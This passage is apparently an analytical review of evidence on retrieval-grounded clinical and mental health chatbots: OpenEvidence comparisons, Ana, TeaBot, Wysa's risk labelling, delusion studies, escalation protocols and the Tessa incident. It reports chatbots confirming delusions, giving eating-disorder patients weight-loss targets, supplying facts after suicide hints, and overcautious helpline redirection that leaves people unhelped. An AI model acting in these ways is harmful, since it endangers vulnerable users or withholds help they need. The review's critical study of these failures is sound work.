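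OpenEvidence's role in the Real-POCQi study deserves more weight than a routine funding disclosure. The company chose when to seek a comparison, and its platform supplied the questions. It emailed 12,000 physicians, of whom 149 (1.2%) completed the evaluation, and those who responded may differ from those who didn't. Feng and colleagues reduced the risk of bias in other ways. None of them is affiliated with the company, they fixed the analysis in advance, and Feng ran it without knowing which system was which. They also released the questions, answers and ratings, so other physicians can grade the answers again.

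### A third comparison

The NOHARM benchmark provides evidence that neither side of the dispute produced. The four clinical tools that did best, from OpenEvidence, Doximity, Amboss and Glass Health, had potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 5.4% of cases, compared with 8.9% to 24.6% for the general models. UpToDate Expert AI didn't take part. Its owner told Palmer that it evaluates research requests for API access carefully because methods vary widely.

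Wu and colleagues kept most of their cases private, which reduces contamination. They also built two systems that had memorised the published cases, to see how memorisation would affect scores. Both scored almost perfectly on the published cases but not on the private ones, and no tool in the study showed that pattern.

They also found something that may help explain the NYU result. They typed about a tenth of the benchmark into clinical tools by hand, and every tool they could also test through an API did worse by hand. The manual tests were a few weeks earlier, so updates could explain some of the difference. Still, the NYU team may have put OpenEvidence and UpToDate at a disadvantage by using their websites. If so, the lower scores could better reflect what a doctor who uses the website would get.

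### Separating the literature from the model

None of these comparisons measures how much the selected literature contributes, because each clinical tool combines a document collection with a search method, a language model, instructions and a way of presenting answers. Suppose good literature adds six points to a tool's score, but the tool's model starts nine points behind the best general one. The tool loses by three points. If the company switches to a model only two points behind, the tool wins by four with the same literature. OpenEvidence updates its product continuously, and Feng and colleagues could find no version number to record.

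Feng and colleagues attribute OpenEvidence's lead to engineering and customisation for its users. The general models they tested could search the web, so the study didn't compare answers with and without evidence. In the NYU study, OpenEvidence scored about the same as Google's AI Overviews, which draw on the open web, so using selected literature doesn't guarantee a higher rating. Earlier experiments suggest that retrieved evidence helps weaker models more than strong ones.

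A fair test would change only the collection of sources, keeping the model and instructions fixed, and then change only the model. Nishisako and colleagues did the first part on a small scale. Their cancer chatbots hallucinated less with the curated site than with Google but left more questions unanswered. In the Yale-led study, a narrower collection sometimes made answers worse. Selecting sources therefore has stronger support as a way to improve what a tool cites than as a way to make its answers more accurate.

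Outside researchers can't run that test on a finished product without the company's help. Nadler told Palmer that OpenEvidence will grant API access case by case, and only if it can advise researchers on their methods. Even with API access, researchers could only compare the whole tool with other whole tools, unless the company also let them replace its model or its library.

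## Does retrieval improve answers to mental health questions?

Researchers have tested retrieval in mental health chatbots far less than in the clinical tools, and what the chatbots retrieve varies more. A chatbot can use a library of journal articles to look up how often a drug causes insomnia, but the library is less useful for replying to someone who writes "I can't face going in tomorrow", because that person hasn't asked for a fact.

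### What counts as evidence here

Facts about disorders and medicines come closest to the evidence used elsewhere in medicine. For example, a leaflet can support the answer to "How long does sertraline take to work?", and the user can open it. Search should be particularly useful for disorders with a small literature, for which Linardon and colleagues found that GPT-4o invented more than a quarter of its references.

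*Constructing a Knowledge-Guided Mental Health Chatbot with LLMs* describes a chatbot that searches diagnostic and treatment manuals for guidance on what a therapist should do. A manual of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which helps people notice and test unhelpful thoughts, might recommend asking a person why they believe a thought. If the chatbot asks "What makes you think your friends dislike you?", its reply contains no claim for a source to support. The manual can show that the question is a recognised technique, but not that this is the right moment to ask it.

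Safety protocols set out what to do when someone may be in danger, including which questions to ask and which helpline to offer. These protocols have to fit the country. For example, developers who built a chatbot for Peru partly from American material removed the American helplines.

Some systems retrieve past conversations that clinicians have labelled, for example as "panic attack" or "no risk". The model receives a new message along with similar past conversations, which help it choose a label. These examples record how clinicians judged other people's messages, so they can't support a medical claim, and for privacy reasons the user shouldn't see them.

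### Four chatbots and how much they let the model write

*Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 studies and found four chatbots that combine a language model with a search of a curated collection.

| Chatbot | Tested with | What the search returns | What the model writes | If nothing matches well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
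| VCounselor | Young adults in China with no diagnosis | Notes on a disorder and how to treat it | Every reply | It asks more questions |
| Woebot (generative version) | American adults | Answers from the company's library | Text to fill gaps in the library | The model answers, subject to filters |
| Ana | Dementia carers in Peru | Checked answers, or documents | An answer from a document, if no checked answer fits | It declines |
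| TeaBot | Students in Kyrgyzstan | Material for challenging a distorted thought | Questions to the student | It abstains |

Ana, a dementia care chatbot, has the clearest rules for when to answer. Espinoza, Cook and colleagues (2025), in *Designing AI-Powered Chatbots for Dementia Care in Peru*, built two versions on one database that Peruvian dementia experts had checked. If a carer asks how to calm her father, who sees strangers in the house, the software compares her question with those in the database. If the similarity score is at least 0.9, both versions return the checked answer, which recommends reassuring him and not arguing about what he sees. If the score is lower, the software looks for a relevant document. When a document scores at least 0.8, version 1 links to it, while version 2 has GPT-3.5 write an answer from it. If no document scores that high, both versions apologise and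 decline to answer.

Seven carers tried both versions and felt more understood by version 2 (4.4 out of 5) than by version 1 (2.7). They all used version 1 first, which may have affected their ratings. Both versions search the same database, so the carers' preference was for generated text and doesn't show that retrieval helped. Espinoza and colleagues themselves call the design of version 2 "potentially unsafe and unreliable for a healthcare context", because nothing reliably stops GPT-3.5 from giving a wrong answer.

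Version 2 also has a "vent" feature, where carers can write about whatever is troubling them and GPT-3.5 replies without any search. Carers are probably most likely to reveal serious distress here, and it is the only working part of the chatbot that doesn't draw on checked material.

TeaBot uses retrieval to ask questions. One model sorts a student's thought into a type of distortion, such as treating a single setback as permanent failure. TeaBot then retrieves material for Socratic questioning, in which a therapist asks questions that lead people to test a thought for themselves. If the first model's confidence is low, TeaBot abstains. Abstaining matters because some bleak thoughts are accurate. A student who writes "My family can't pay next term's fees" may be right, and questioning that thought could feel insulting. But abstention prevents this mistake only if the model's confidence is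 low in such cases.

*VCounselor* (Zhang, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) leaves the model the most freedom. It uses notes on each disorder in the DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual. The software extracts keywords from what the user writes and compares them with the descriptions of the disorders. It asks questions until one disorder matches well enough, then gives the model the strategies for treating that disorder. This method seems poorly suited to the study's participants, none of whom had a diagnosis. Someone who sleeps badly before exams will use words that appear in the descriptions of several disorders without having any of them.

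The study had 18 participants in six groups of three. Among the groups that saw only text, average satisfaction on a scale from 3 to 21 was 15.7 for the model with the DSM-5 notes, 8.3 for a model trained on counselling cases and 7.0 for a general model. With only three people in each group, one or two could have produced much of this gap. The trained model was also a weak comparison, because it kept repeating vague questions and some participants said they felt offended. Three counsellors who reviewed VCounselor's conversations judged its analysis of the user's problem accurate 98% of the time, but judged the replies it suggested inappropriate 24% of the time.

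It is less clear whether Woebot used retrieval. According to Olisaeloka and colleagues, it retrieved answers from a library of educational material, and the model wrote only what the library lacked. But the company's own report of the trial, *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention* (Campellone, Flom and colleagues, 2025), lists no retrieval step among the safeguards and describes the embedding model as a classifier that catches off-topic messages.

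In that trial, 160 adults used either the generative version or one with scripted replies for two weeks. The staff checked all 2,207 generated messages and found none that gave medical advice, made a diagnosis, used offensive language or answered an off-topic question. Four were undesirable in other ways, including one that told a hungover user that drinking too much "can mean having a good time and creating memories." Filters, a list of banned words and strict prompts all ran at the same time, so the trial can't show how much any one of them helped. Woebot's makers have since withdrawn the app (*App-based conversational agents for tinnitus distress and mental health*).

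### Searching always, never or sometimes

Of these studies, only *When Retrieval Helps* (Kim and Choi, 2026) tested the same questions with and without retrieval. Kim and Choi trained Gemma-4-E4B, a small open model from Google, on counselling questions and answers, and assembled 40 public documents on coping, disorders and safety. They compared three policies: never search, always search, and search only when it seems useful. Searches used BM25 and returned three short passages.

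One test had 100 questions from real patients, and the other had 120 questions that experts had written to provoke six kinds of mistake. Language models did most of the grading. The table shows average ratings out of 5 and failure counts calculated from the published rates, assuming 20 questions for each kind of mistake.

| Version | Overall quality | Empathy | Specificity | Gave medical advice (of 100) | Failures (of 120) |
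|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no search | 4.39 | 4.92 | 3.99 | 4 | 0 |
| Trained model, no search | 4.15 | 4.81 | 3.92 | 0 | 3 |
| Trained model, always searches | 4.12 | 4.78 | 3.97 | 1 | 11 |
| Trained model, sometimes searches | 4.17 | 4.83 | 3.96 | 0 | 3 |

Always searching made the trained model's answers slightly more specific and slightly worse overall. The average drop of 0.03 across 100 answers is equivalent to three answers each losing one point, which could easily happen by chance.

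The rise in failures from 3 to 11 is more convincing, though it comes mostly from one kind of mistake. Failures related to therapy rose from 2 of 20 to 8 of 20, and those involving unfounded assumptions rose from 0 to 2. Oh and colleagues think that retrieved passages push answers towards directive, clinical guidance. This seems plausible because the documents cover techniques such as behavioural activation, which treats depression by scheduling worthwhile activities. A model given a page on the technique will tend to recommend it, whether or not it suits the person. Campellone and colleagues have a related worry that ready answers from generative models in general may replace the guided self-discovery that therapy depends on.

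Someone who wanted to know about a technique might find such an answer helpful, so how bad the result looks depends partly on whether readers accept the benchmark's premise that a chatbot shouldn't give that kind of advice after a single message.

### How the selective policy decides

The selective policy begins with a fixed set of safety patterns. Messages about suicide, abuse or unsafe use of medicines always trigger a search of the safety documents. For any other message, the model drafts an answer without searching, then rates three things from 1 to 5: the need for information (I), the need for coping advice (C), and how vague the draft is (V). It searches if either of these conditions holds:

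max(I, C) ≥ 4  or  (I + C + V) / 3 ≥ 3.25

Suppose Tom writes that his girlfriend left last week and he just wanted to tell someone. The model rates his message I = 1, C = 3 and V = 3. The larger of the two needs is 3 and the average of the three ratings is 2.33. Both are below their thresholds, so Tom gets the draft without a leaflet on grief added.

Amina writes that she keeps having panic attacks on the bus and asks what is happening to her. The ratings are I = 4, C = 3 and V = 2. The average is only 3.0, but her need for information (I) reaches 4, so the system searches the documents that explain disorders and writes a new answer.

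The average matters only when the draft is vague. If neither need reaches 4, the three ratings must add up to at least 10 for their average to pass 3.25, so V must be 4 or 5. If the software can't read the model's ratings, it sets all three to 3, which is below both thresholds, so the rule defaults to not searching.

The weak point is that the model rates its own draft. If it has misunderstood Amina and written a confident, specific answer to the wrong problem, it may rate the draft as not vague and so not look for more information.

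### How much the selective policy achieved

With these thresholds, the system searched for only 9 of the 100 patients' questions and 9 of the 120 difficult ones, so nearly all its answers were the same as without search and it could hardly have done much worse than without it. Its 0.02 lead in overall quality amounts to two rating points across nine answers. Lowering the second threshold from 3.25 to 2.25 raised the share of patients' questions that triggered a search to 38%, but quality didn't improve and failures on the difficult questions rose from 3 to 5. The experiment supports searching less often with this model and these documents, but it gives little reason to think that the system picks out the questions where searching helps.

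A small expert audit, apparently of about 16 questions, was inconclusive. Experts preferred the answer that used search selectively 7 times, the one that always used search 5 times and the one without search 4 times. But they raised concerns about safety or professional boundaries slightly less often for no search (9 times) than for selective search (10 times), and most often for constant search (12 times).

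The original model, before any training on counselling data, was rated highest for quality, empathy and specificity and had no failures on the difficult questions. However, it gave medical advice in four of its answers to patients, and training eliminated this advice. Oh and colleagues didn't test the original model with search, so the harm from constant searching may be limited to a small model that training had already made worse in some respects. The result still fits the Yale-led findings on irrelevant passages.

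### Finding risky messages with labelled examples

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation in LLMs for Mental Health* (Gupta, Surolia and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger benefit, but for a different task. The researchers work for Wysa, which sells a mental health chatbot. They tested whether six models could sort 1,680 messages into categories that the company's clinicians had chosen. With retrieval on, each model also received examples from a separate set that the clinicians had labelled.

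| Model | Correct without examples | Correct with examples | Mistakes corrected | Correct labels lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 48.3% | 72.7% | 535 | 124 |
| o4-mini | 71.4% | 79.2% | 212 | 81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 76.1% | 82.6% | 184 | 76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.0% | 77.0% | 172 | 189 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78.1% | 82.0% | 154 | 88 |
| GPT-5 mini | 78.5% | 80.1% | 114 | 87 |

The weakest model gained 24 percentage points, while the other five gained at most 8, and the changes for GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro could be due to chance. The weakest model also gained most in the Yale-led experiments. Starting accuracy doesn't fully explain the gains, because Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro began within two points of each other but only Claude improved, by 6 points.

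For GPT-4.1 nano, the examples mattered most in serious cases. Without them, it recognised 4 of 148 messages about child abuse and labelled most of the rest "no risk". With them, it recognised 74 but still missed the other half. For this test, the team switched off the other safeguards in Wysa's product, including fixed rules and human review.

The examples also led to more false alarms. With them, Gemini 2.5 Pro found 86% of panic attacks, up from 56% without them, but the share of its panic labels that were correct fell from 91% to 64%. The paper reports that the share of harmless messages the model correctly left alone fell from 90.1% to 75.2%. The paper's other statistics for that category fit a fall from about 67% to 52% better, so one set of figures must contain an error. Both sets imply roughly 15 extra false alarms per 100 harmless messages.

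Most messages in ordinary use are presumably harmless, so those extra false alarms add up. If 950 of 1,000 messages are harmless and 50 involve some risk, a false alarm rate of 10% flags about 95 harmless messages, and a rate of 25% flags about 238. Gupta and colleagues consider this acceptable because a flagged user is only directed to a helpline, whereas a user in danger whose message goes unnoticed gets nothing. That reasoning assumes users don't mind the interruption, but someone who gets a helpline number after describing an ordinary bad day may stop confiding in the chatbot.

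The seven categories tested were illegal activity, harm towards others, abuse of a child, panic attack, trauma, attempts to manipulate the chatbot, and no risk. Self-harm was not among them, although the abstract gives it as an example of what the clinicians labelled. The results therefore provide no direct evidence that retrieval helps a chatbot recognise someone who is suicidal, and failing to do so is probably what people fear most from these products.

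The test may also have been easier than real use. The team removed messages whose intent nobody could identify, and drew the stored examples from the same set of Wysa conversations as the test messages. Another company's users, or Wysa's own users in a new country, may express panic in ways unlike any stored example. All six models date from 2025 and stronger ones have since replaced them, so a developer choosing a model today will probably see a gain closer to GPT-5 mini's than to GPT-4.1 nano's.

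### No trial has isolated the effect on patients

Ratings and labels don't measure whether people get better. To find out whether grounding helps patients, researchers would have to randomly assign people to the same chatbot with or without retrieval, then compare their symptoms and any harm. None of the reviews or trials described here reports such an experiment.

*Large Language Model–Based Chatbots and Agentic AI for Mental Health Counseling* (Cho, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 20 studies of counselling systems and lists retrieval as a feature of 14. None of the 20 studies reported a registered randomised trial or independent clinical validation. The count of 14 is also doubtful, because it includes Psy-LLM, a Chinese counselling model that Olisaeloka and colleagues also reviewed but did not list among the systems that use retrieval. Reviewers can't compare chatbots with and without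 retrieval if they disagree about which ones have it.

Randomised trials of mental health chatbots compare whole products, so, as with the clinical tools, they can't show what retrieval contributes. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, assigned 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, to ChatGPT or to questionnaires alone. In *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI*, 540 people used either a generative CBT app or digital workbooks for six weeks.

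Carrington, Filienko and colleagues came closer to testing the effect of retrieval in 2025, when 28 family carers each tried four versions of a problem-solving chatbot. The best versions used retrieval, but their prompts also included worked examples, so the two effects can't be separated. The carers rated the chatbot's empathy and their bond with it, but the study didn't track their symptoms.

*The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress*, a 2025 meta-analysis, found that "retrieval-based" chatbots reduced psychosomatic symptoms more than generative ones did. This probably isn't evidence about RAG, because the term usually has an older meaning in this field. *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools* explains that retrieval-based chatbots use predefined responses or static data. The result also rests on only five studies divided among several types of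 chatbot. If it holds up, it favours prewritten answers, such as those in the first version of Ana.

Campellone and colleagues call for a "dismantling study", which would remove Woebot's safeguards one at a time to measure what each contributes. Size is a serious obstacle. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual standard of significance, a trial needs roughly this many people in each group:

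n ≈ 16 / d²

The difference between the groups, d, is measured in standard deviations. If a chatbot as a whole improves symptoms by 0.3 standard deviations, about 180 people per group are enough to detect the effect. If retrieval accounts for only 0.1 of those 0.3 standard deviations, detecting its contribution takes about 1,600 people per group, many more than any of these trials had.

Detecting changes in rare harms would require still larger groups. A trial would need about 24,000 people per group to detect a fall in serious incidents from 2 in 1,000 users to 1 in 1,000. A company with millions of users could run a trial of that size, but it would first have to define an incident. Of the 21 studies that Olisaeloka and colleagues reviewed, only two reported formal monitoring of adverse events, and none defined what counts as an adverse event from a chatbot.

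## How can an accurate, well-sourced answer harm a person in distress?

An adverse event from a chatbot is hard to define partly because the same answer can help one person and harm another. Checking that an answer is true and supported by its sources isn't enough to show that it's safe, because harm also depends on who is asking, when and why.

In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) measured how much an answer's safety depends on who asked. They collected answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to general questions about health and money. A language model rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, once without any information about the person asking and once with a profile of them. For highly vulnerable people, the rating of the same answer fell from 5 (safe) to 3 (somewhat unsafe). Adding up to five personal details to the question didn't fully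 close the gap, even when professionals had chosen the details that mattered most.

Those people were invented, but *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) analysed 15,555 real health conversations that ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan had donated. A language model rated the answers with and without a profile drawn from each user's earlier conversations. Of the conversations it rated safe without the profile, it rated about one in four unsafe with it. Ratings changed most for fitness advice, followed by advice on emotional wellbeing. Fasting, for example, may be harmless for a healthy adult but dangerous for someone with an eating disorder.

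No clinician checked these ratings, and a judge that has just read a list of someone's illnesses may overestimate the danger. ChatGPT also may not have had access to the earlier conversations when it answered.

### A factual question after bad news

Sometimes the message itself shows that a person may be at risk. In *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses*, Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025) wrote ten short messages, two for each of five psychiatric symptoms. In one, a person mentions having just lost a job and then asks a factual question. The question could be innocent on its own, but after the mention of the job loss it hints at suicide. The researchers counted a reply as inappropriate if it supplied the facts.

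In one test, GPT-4o expressed sympathy, suggested contacting a mental health professional, and then gave the requested information anyway. An encyclopedia could have supported that information, but a citation would only have made it more useful to someone planning suicide.

The models responded appropriately to about 80% of the messages that suggested suicidal thoughts. Sixteen human therapists responded appropriately 93% of the time across all symptoms. Five commercial therapy chatbots responded appropriately only about 50% of the time, although the team had just ten replies from each.

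The test used two messages per symptom, so these percentages are weak evidence of how a model would handle other hints. The models, GPT-4o and several versions of Llama, are also old now. But the team's prompt included a summary of ten clinical guidelines and manuals, which improved the results considerably, and ordinary users don't give models that help.

Refusing to give the facts isn't enough either. Suicide prevention courses for the public teach people to ask someone directly about suicide, persuade them to accept help and connect them with it. If the person isn't suicidal, the question causes only a moment's awkwardness.

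### Tessa

In 2023, a chatbot called Tessa gave dieting advice to people who asked it about eating disorders. The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, was promoting Tessa as it closed its helpline. Sharon Maxwell, who had struggled with an eating disorder for years, asked Tessa how it supported people like her. According to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023), Tessa soon gave her weight-loss and calorie targets. Maxwell said the advice "might sound benign to the general listener" but that a focus on losing weight fuels an eating disorder.

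Alexis Conason, who treats people with eating disorders, told the chatbot Tessa that she hated her body, which her patients often say about their own. Tessa's reply mentioned losing weight in a healthy and sustainable way. Conason objected, in KSHB's *Chatbot intended to help people with eating disorders turns harmful*, that there is no healthy way to encourage deliberate weight loss in this group. A weight-loss page for the general public could have supported what Tessa wrote, and a search for pages similar to Conason's message might well have found one.

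Tessa, which people often cite as a failure of generative AI, could originally give only prewritten responses, according to Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist who helped lead the team that built it. In 2022, Cass, the company that ran Tessa, added a feature that could generate new answers. Cass's chief executive, Michiel Rauws, said NEDA's contract covered the change, while NEDA said nobody had told it. In a statement to Cheddar's *How chatbots are replacing humans on eating disorder help line*, NEDA said the arrangement allowed no generative programming.

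Fitzsimmons-Craft read Maxwell's conversation and thought the advice looked like AI-generated ad-libs, according to WMAR's *Chatbot intended to help people with eating disorders turns harmful*. The advice therefore probably came from the chatbot's generative AI feature.

Earlier, in October 2022, Tessa told the director of another eating disorder charity to choose "healthy" snacks over "unhealthy" ones. Rauws said this text was scripted, but Fitzsimmons-Craft denied that her team had written it. If Rauws was right, prewritten answers didn't fully protect users, because somebody had written this one without thinking of the people who would read it.

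### Should a chatbot correct a delusion?

Bluntly confronting someone about a delusion, a fixed false belief, can make them defensive and damage their trust in the person trying to help, even if the correction is accurate and well sourced. Psychiatrists therefore question such beliefs only cautiously. *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) summarises the clinical guidance as "non-collusive empathy", which means acknowledging the person's distress, asking how the belief affects them, and steering them towards safety and care without agreeing that the belief is true.

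Suppose a woman writes that her tablets are blocking a message meant for her, and asks how long they take to leave the body. The leaflet that comes with the tablets could support an exact answer, but giving it would help her act on the delusion. Citing papers to show that no such message exists would probably end the conversation. A better reply might say that this sounds frightening, ask whether she has stopped taking the tablets and how she is sleeping, and encourage her to talk to whoever prescribed them.

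Aquilina and colleagues tested how models handle such conversations. They drew on 40 reported cases of chatbots reinforcing delusions to create 30 fictional people. A language model played each person over 16 turns, moving from casual chat to growing distress and finally to self-harm, suicidal thoughts or an intent to harm others. Each person had two versions, one with distress alone and one with the same distress plus a delusion, such as believing they had a spiritual mission. The full study had 4,200 conversations with six models.

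When the person had a delusion, GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed it in fewer than 5% of turns. Llama-3.3-70B did so in 41%, and three smaller open models in 53% to 61%. The smaller models were also less likely to direct the person to help when there was a delusion than when there was distress alone. In the most dangerous phase, OLMo-3-7B suggested help at least once in 66% of the conversations with distress alone and 22% of those with a delusion. For Qwen3-30B, the figures were 37% and 11%. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 intervened more often when there was a delusion.

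The weaker models did recognise the distress. When the researchers asked them to rate it, they rated it at least moderate in 88% to 99% of the late turns with a delusion, almost as often as in those without one. Accepting the person's premise turn after turn was correlated with fewer interventions in the conversations with delusions, but not in the others. Aquilina and colleagues suggest that each unchallenged premise makes it harder for a model to change course later, though their evidence for this is a correlation.

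The conversations used simulated people, lasted 16 turns and covered only three kinds of delusion, so they are a limited basis for predicting what happens to a real person over months. Still, the comparison between the two versions is fairly convincing because the conversations were paired.

Moore and colleagues also tested how models respond to delusions, and GPT-4o and the largest Llama model responded appropriately only about 45% of the time. One message came from someone who believed they were dead, and a reply passed only if it told them that they were probably alive. Every model failed, though all of them asked to hear more. That could be a reasonable start under the guidance that Aquilina and colleagues describe, so the test may have been too strict. But one commercial chatbot clearly colluded with the delusion by sympathising with the person's feelings "after passing away".

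### Recognising risk and knowing what to do

Recognizing risk is therefore only part of a safe response. In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) separated recognizing risk from responding to it. They gave eight models social media posts in which people disclosed suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The prompts included labels describing the risk, a response protocol written with clinicians, both, or neither. A language model checked each reply for 29 faults, such as ignoring the person's distress or giving wrong information.

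When models received only the post, between 18% and 64% of their replies to about 1,500 Reddit posts had at least one fault, depending on the model. Adding the labels made four of the eight models worse and none significantly better. Llama-3.1-8B almost stopped refusing to engage, but its share of faulty replies rose from 56% to 72%. On another set of posts, labels made Gemma-3-27B less likely to ignore distress but raised the share of its replies with inaccurate information from 14% to 63%. The inaccuracies included irrelevant helplines and unnecessary advice to escalate.

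The protocol alone reduced faults in 22 of 24 comparisons. With both the protocol and the labels, 2% to 3% of replies to the Reddit posts had a fault. The size of this improvement should be treated with some caution, because the same research group developed both the protocol and the list of faults, and a model that follows the protocol will tend to avoid the listed faults. Fault counts also don't show whether a suicidal person would feel helped.

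Aquilina and colleagues found that having a model assess distress before replying made it less likely to enable harm, but only when the user's message contained no delusion. Models confirmed delusions less when they first checked for one and wrote themselves advice on how to respond. However, OLMo-3-7B missed the delusion in 80% of delusional messages, and Llama-3.1-8B falsely detected one in 62% of messages that had none.

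These systems ground their replies in clinical evidence without mentioning or citing it. A person in crisis has little use for a reference to a screening questionnaire, but the developer and anyone auditing the chatbot need to inspect the source.

### Escalation across a whole conversation

Retrieving labelled examples, as Wysa did, can help a model recognise a risky message, but risk often emerges gradually. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (Areias, Botelho and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reads each new message together with everything before it. A small model flags possible risk, and a second model assesses whether the danger is real, since people also use violent metaphors and describe crises from years ago. If the second model confirms the risk, the software gives the chatbot a protocol based on suicide screening and safety planning.

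The researchers simulated conversations based on real accounts of mental health problems. When the system confirmed a risk, they continued the conversation twice from the same point, once with the protocol and once without it. Five psychologists who didn't know about the comparison judged the replies. They wanted a clear, proportionate response that asked about safety, offered suitable crisis resources and included follow-up. The table shows the estimated percentage of replies in each category.

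| Response to risk | GPT-5-chat, without | GPT-5-chat, with | Qwen3.5-27B, without | Qwen3.5-27B, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proper escalation | 62.9% | 88.5% | 28.3% | 87.5% |
| Too little | 31.5% | 6.2% | 63.9% | 4.3% |
| None | 1.6% | 0.1% | 1.3% | 0.1% |
| Too much | 3.9% | 5.2% | 6.5% | 8.1% |

The protocol nearly closed the gap between the two models. The gains are uncertain, especially for GPT-5-chat, which could plausibly have improved by anywhere from 7 to 50 percentage points. The psychologists also agreed only moderately on what counted as proper escalation.

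The system eventually flagged 92% of the conversations in which at least one psychologist saw a risk, but it was often late. In 55 of 264 such conversations (21%), it flagged the risk two or more turns after the psychologists did. During those turns, a chatbot may answer a dangerous question as if it were a homework question.

It also flagged about 15% of the safe conversations, and the team didn't assess how the chatbot's replies changed in those cases. Most of the researchers work for Sword Health, a digital health company, so an independent test with real conversations would be valuable.

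### Rules that software can check

A protocol in a prompt is still a request, and the model may not follow it. Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues (2026), in *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules*, instead check the reply before the user sees it. Two doctoral trainees in clinical psychology settled four rules:

- If there is a crisis or a risk of self-harm, the reply must include a recognised crisis resource.
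- If severity is moderate or higher, it must refer the person to a licensed professional.
- It must never give a dose or instructions for taking a medicine that it names.
- If the conversation involves self-harm or disordered eating, it must not give a numeric target or affirm the behaviour.

The last rule would have stopped Tessa's figures if the software had recognised the context. The rule on medicines would block even a correct dose taken from an official leaflet, which is the kind of answer that retrieval is meant to improve.

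A language model first answers fifteen factual questions about the message and the reply, such as whether the person mentions lethal means. Software answers a sixteenth by searching the reply for 911 and 988, the American emergency and crisis numbers. Ordinary program logic then applies the rules to these answers to decide whether to pass the reply, add a referral or replace it. The researchers used a theorem prover to verify that the rules were consistent. Every decision can be traced to a rule and the facts behind it.

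The researchers compared this with asking the same model, Llama-3.3-70B, to judge replies against the rules directly. The model marked 55 of 65 replies that already contained a crisis resource as needing one. When they asked it only whether those 55 replies contained a resource, it identified one in 54. Breaking the judgement into small questions evidently helped here.

But the rule checker raised more false alarms. It flagged 48.1% of the 81 messages that the clinicians thought needed no crisis resource, while the judge flagged 28.4%. Each missed 2 of the 13 real violations.

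On 500 borderline health questions, the checker replaced 6% of replies before the team revised its specification and 16% afterwards. After the revision, it passed only 56 replies unchanged. Most of the increase in replacements came from rewording the questions put to the language model, which left more facts undetermined. When a fact is undetermined, the checker treats the more dangerous possibility as true.

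The clinicians saw these drawbacks and chose to keep the cautious setting, but Lyu and colleagues say the system isn't ready for users. It also processes only one message and one reply, so it would miss a risk that becomes clear over several turns.

### When caution leaves people alone

A false alarm like the ones in these tests could give someone a hotline number instead of an answer. A referral can also fail people who are in danger. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025), a study of people who used AI during a mental health crisis, quotes one who complained that "it mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline." This person never called and went to sleep instead.

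In interviews for *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a disabled user objected to refusals that suggested a walk outside, and avoided 988 because the service had once checked their location. Clinicians in that study worried that redirecting people could make them feel abandoned. *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) argues that an abrupt refusal during a supportive conversation can cause psychological harm, which might increase the physical danger the refusal was meant to reduce. That is plausible, but these accounts can't show how often it happens.

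Many models now rarely refuse outright. In Goel and colleagues' tests without labels or a protocol, Phi-4-mini failed to engage with 21% to 28% of disclosures, but most of the other models almost always engaged.

Chatbots differ much more in what they do after a referral. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots in September 2026. The simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts and then declined outside help up to ten times. All the chatbots recommended help, nearly always in their first reply. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped recommending it at the first refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash continued through an average of 9.94 refusals. In all five pairs of consecutive versions, the newer version stopped sooner.

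Some chatbots kept asking about the user's safety after they stopped recommending outside help. The four Claude models asked in nearly every reply after a refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash almost never asked once the user had changed the subject. But chatbots that stopped recommending help sooner also tended to present themselves as the person's support, whereas suicide prevention training aims to connect people with others.

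Nepal and colleagues don't know how persistent a chatbot should be. Their simulated user refused in the same words every time, while a real person might explain or relent. California has required companion chatbots to refer suicidal users to crisis services since January 2026, but current laws don't specify what to do when someone refuses the referral. Training for the public recommends finding out what keeps the person from seeking help. Of 8,818 replies that urged the user to seek help, 173 (2%) included a question about this. That question might have mattered more to the person who feared a location check than being given the crisis number again.

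## Do readers check the sources, and should safety depend on it?

A citation protects people only if someone checks the source, so whether citations make health answers safer depends partly on what readers do with the links.

### How often people open the links

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) used browsing records rather than self-reports. In March 2025, 900 American adults who had agreed to tracking made 68,879 Google searches, and 12,593 of these produced an AI summary. People clicked a link in the summary on 1% of visits to results pages that had one. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary.

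The summaries may not have caused all of that last difference. Google showed one for 53% of searches with ten or more words but 8% of searches with one or two, and people who type a whole question may want only a quick answer. The 1% figure doesn't depend on that comparison. Pew recorded at most three sources per summary and collected them in April, so it would have missed some clicks, but even if it missed two-thirds of them, the rate would be only 3%.

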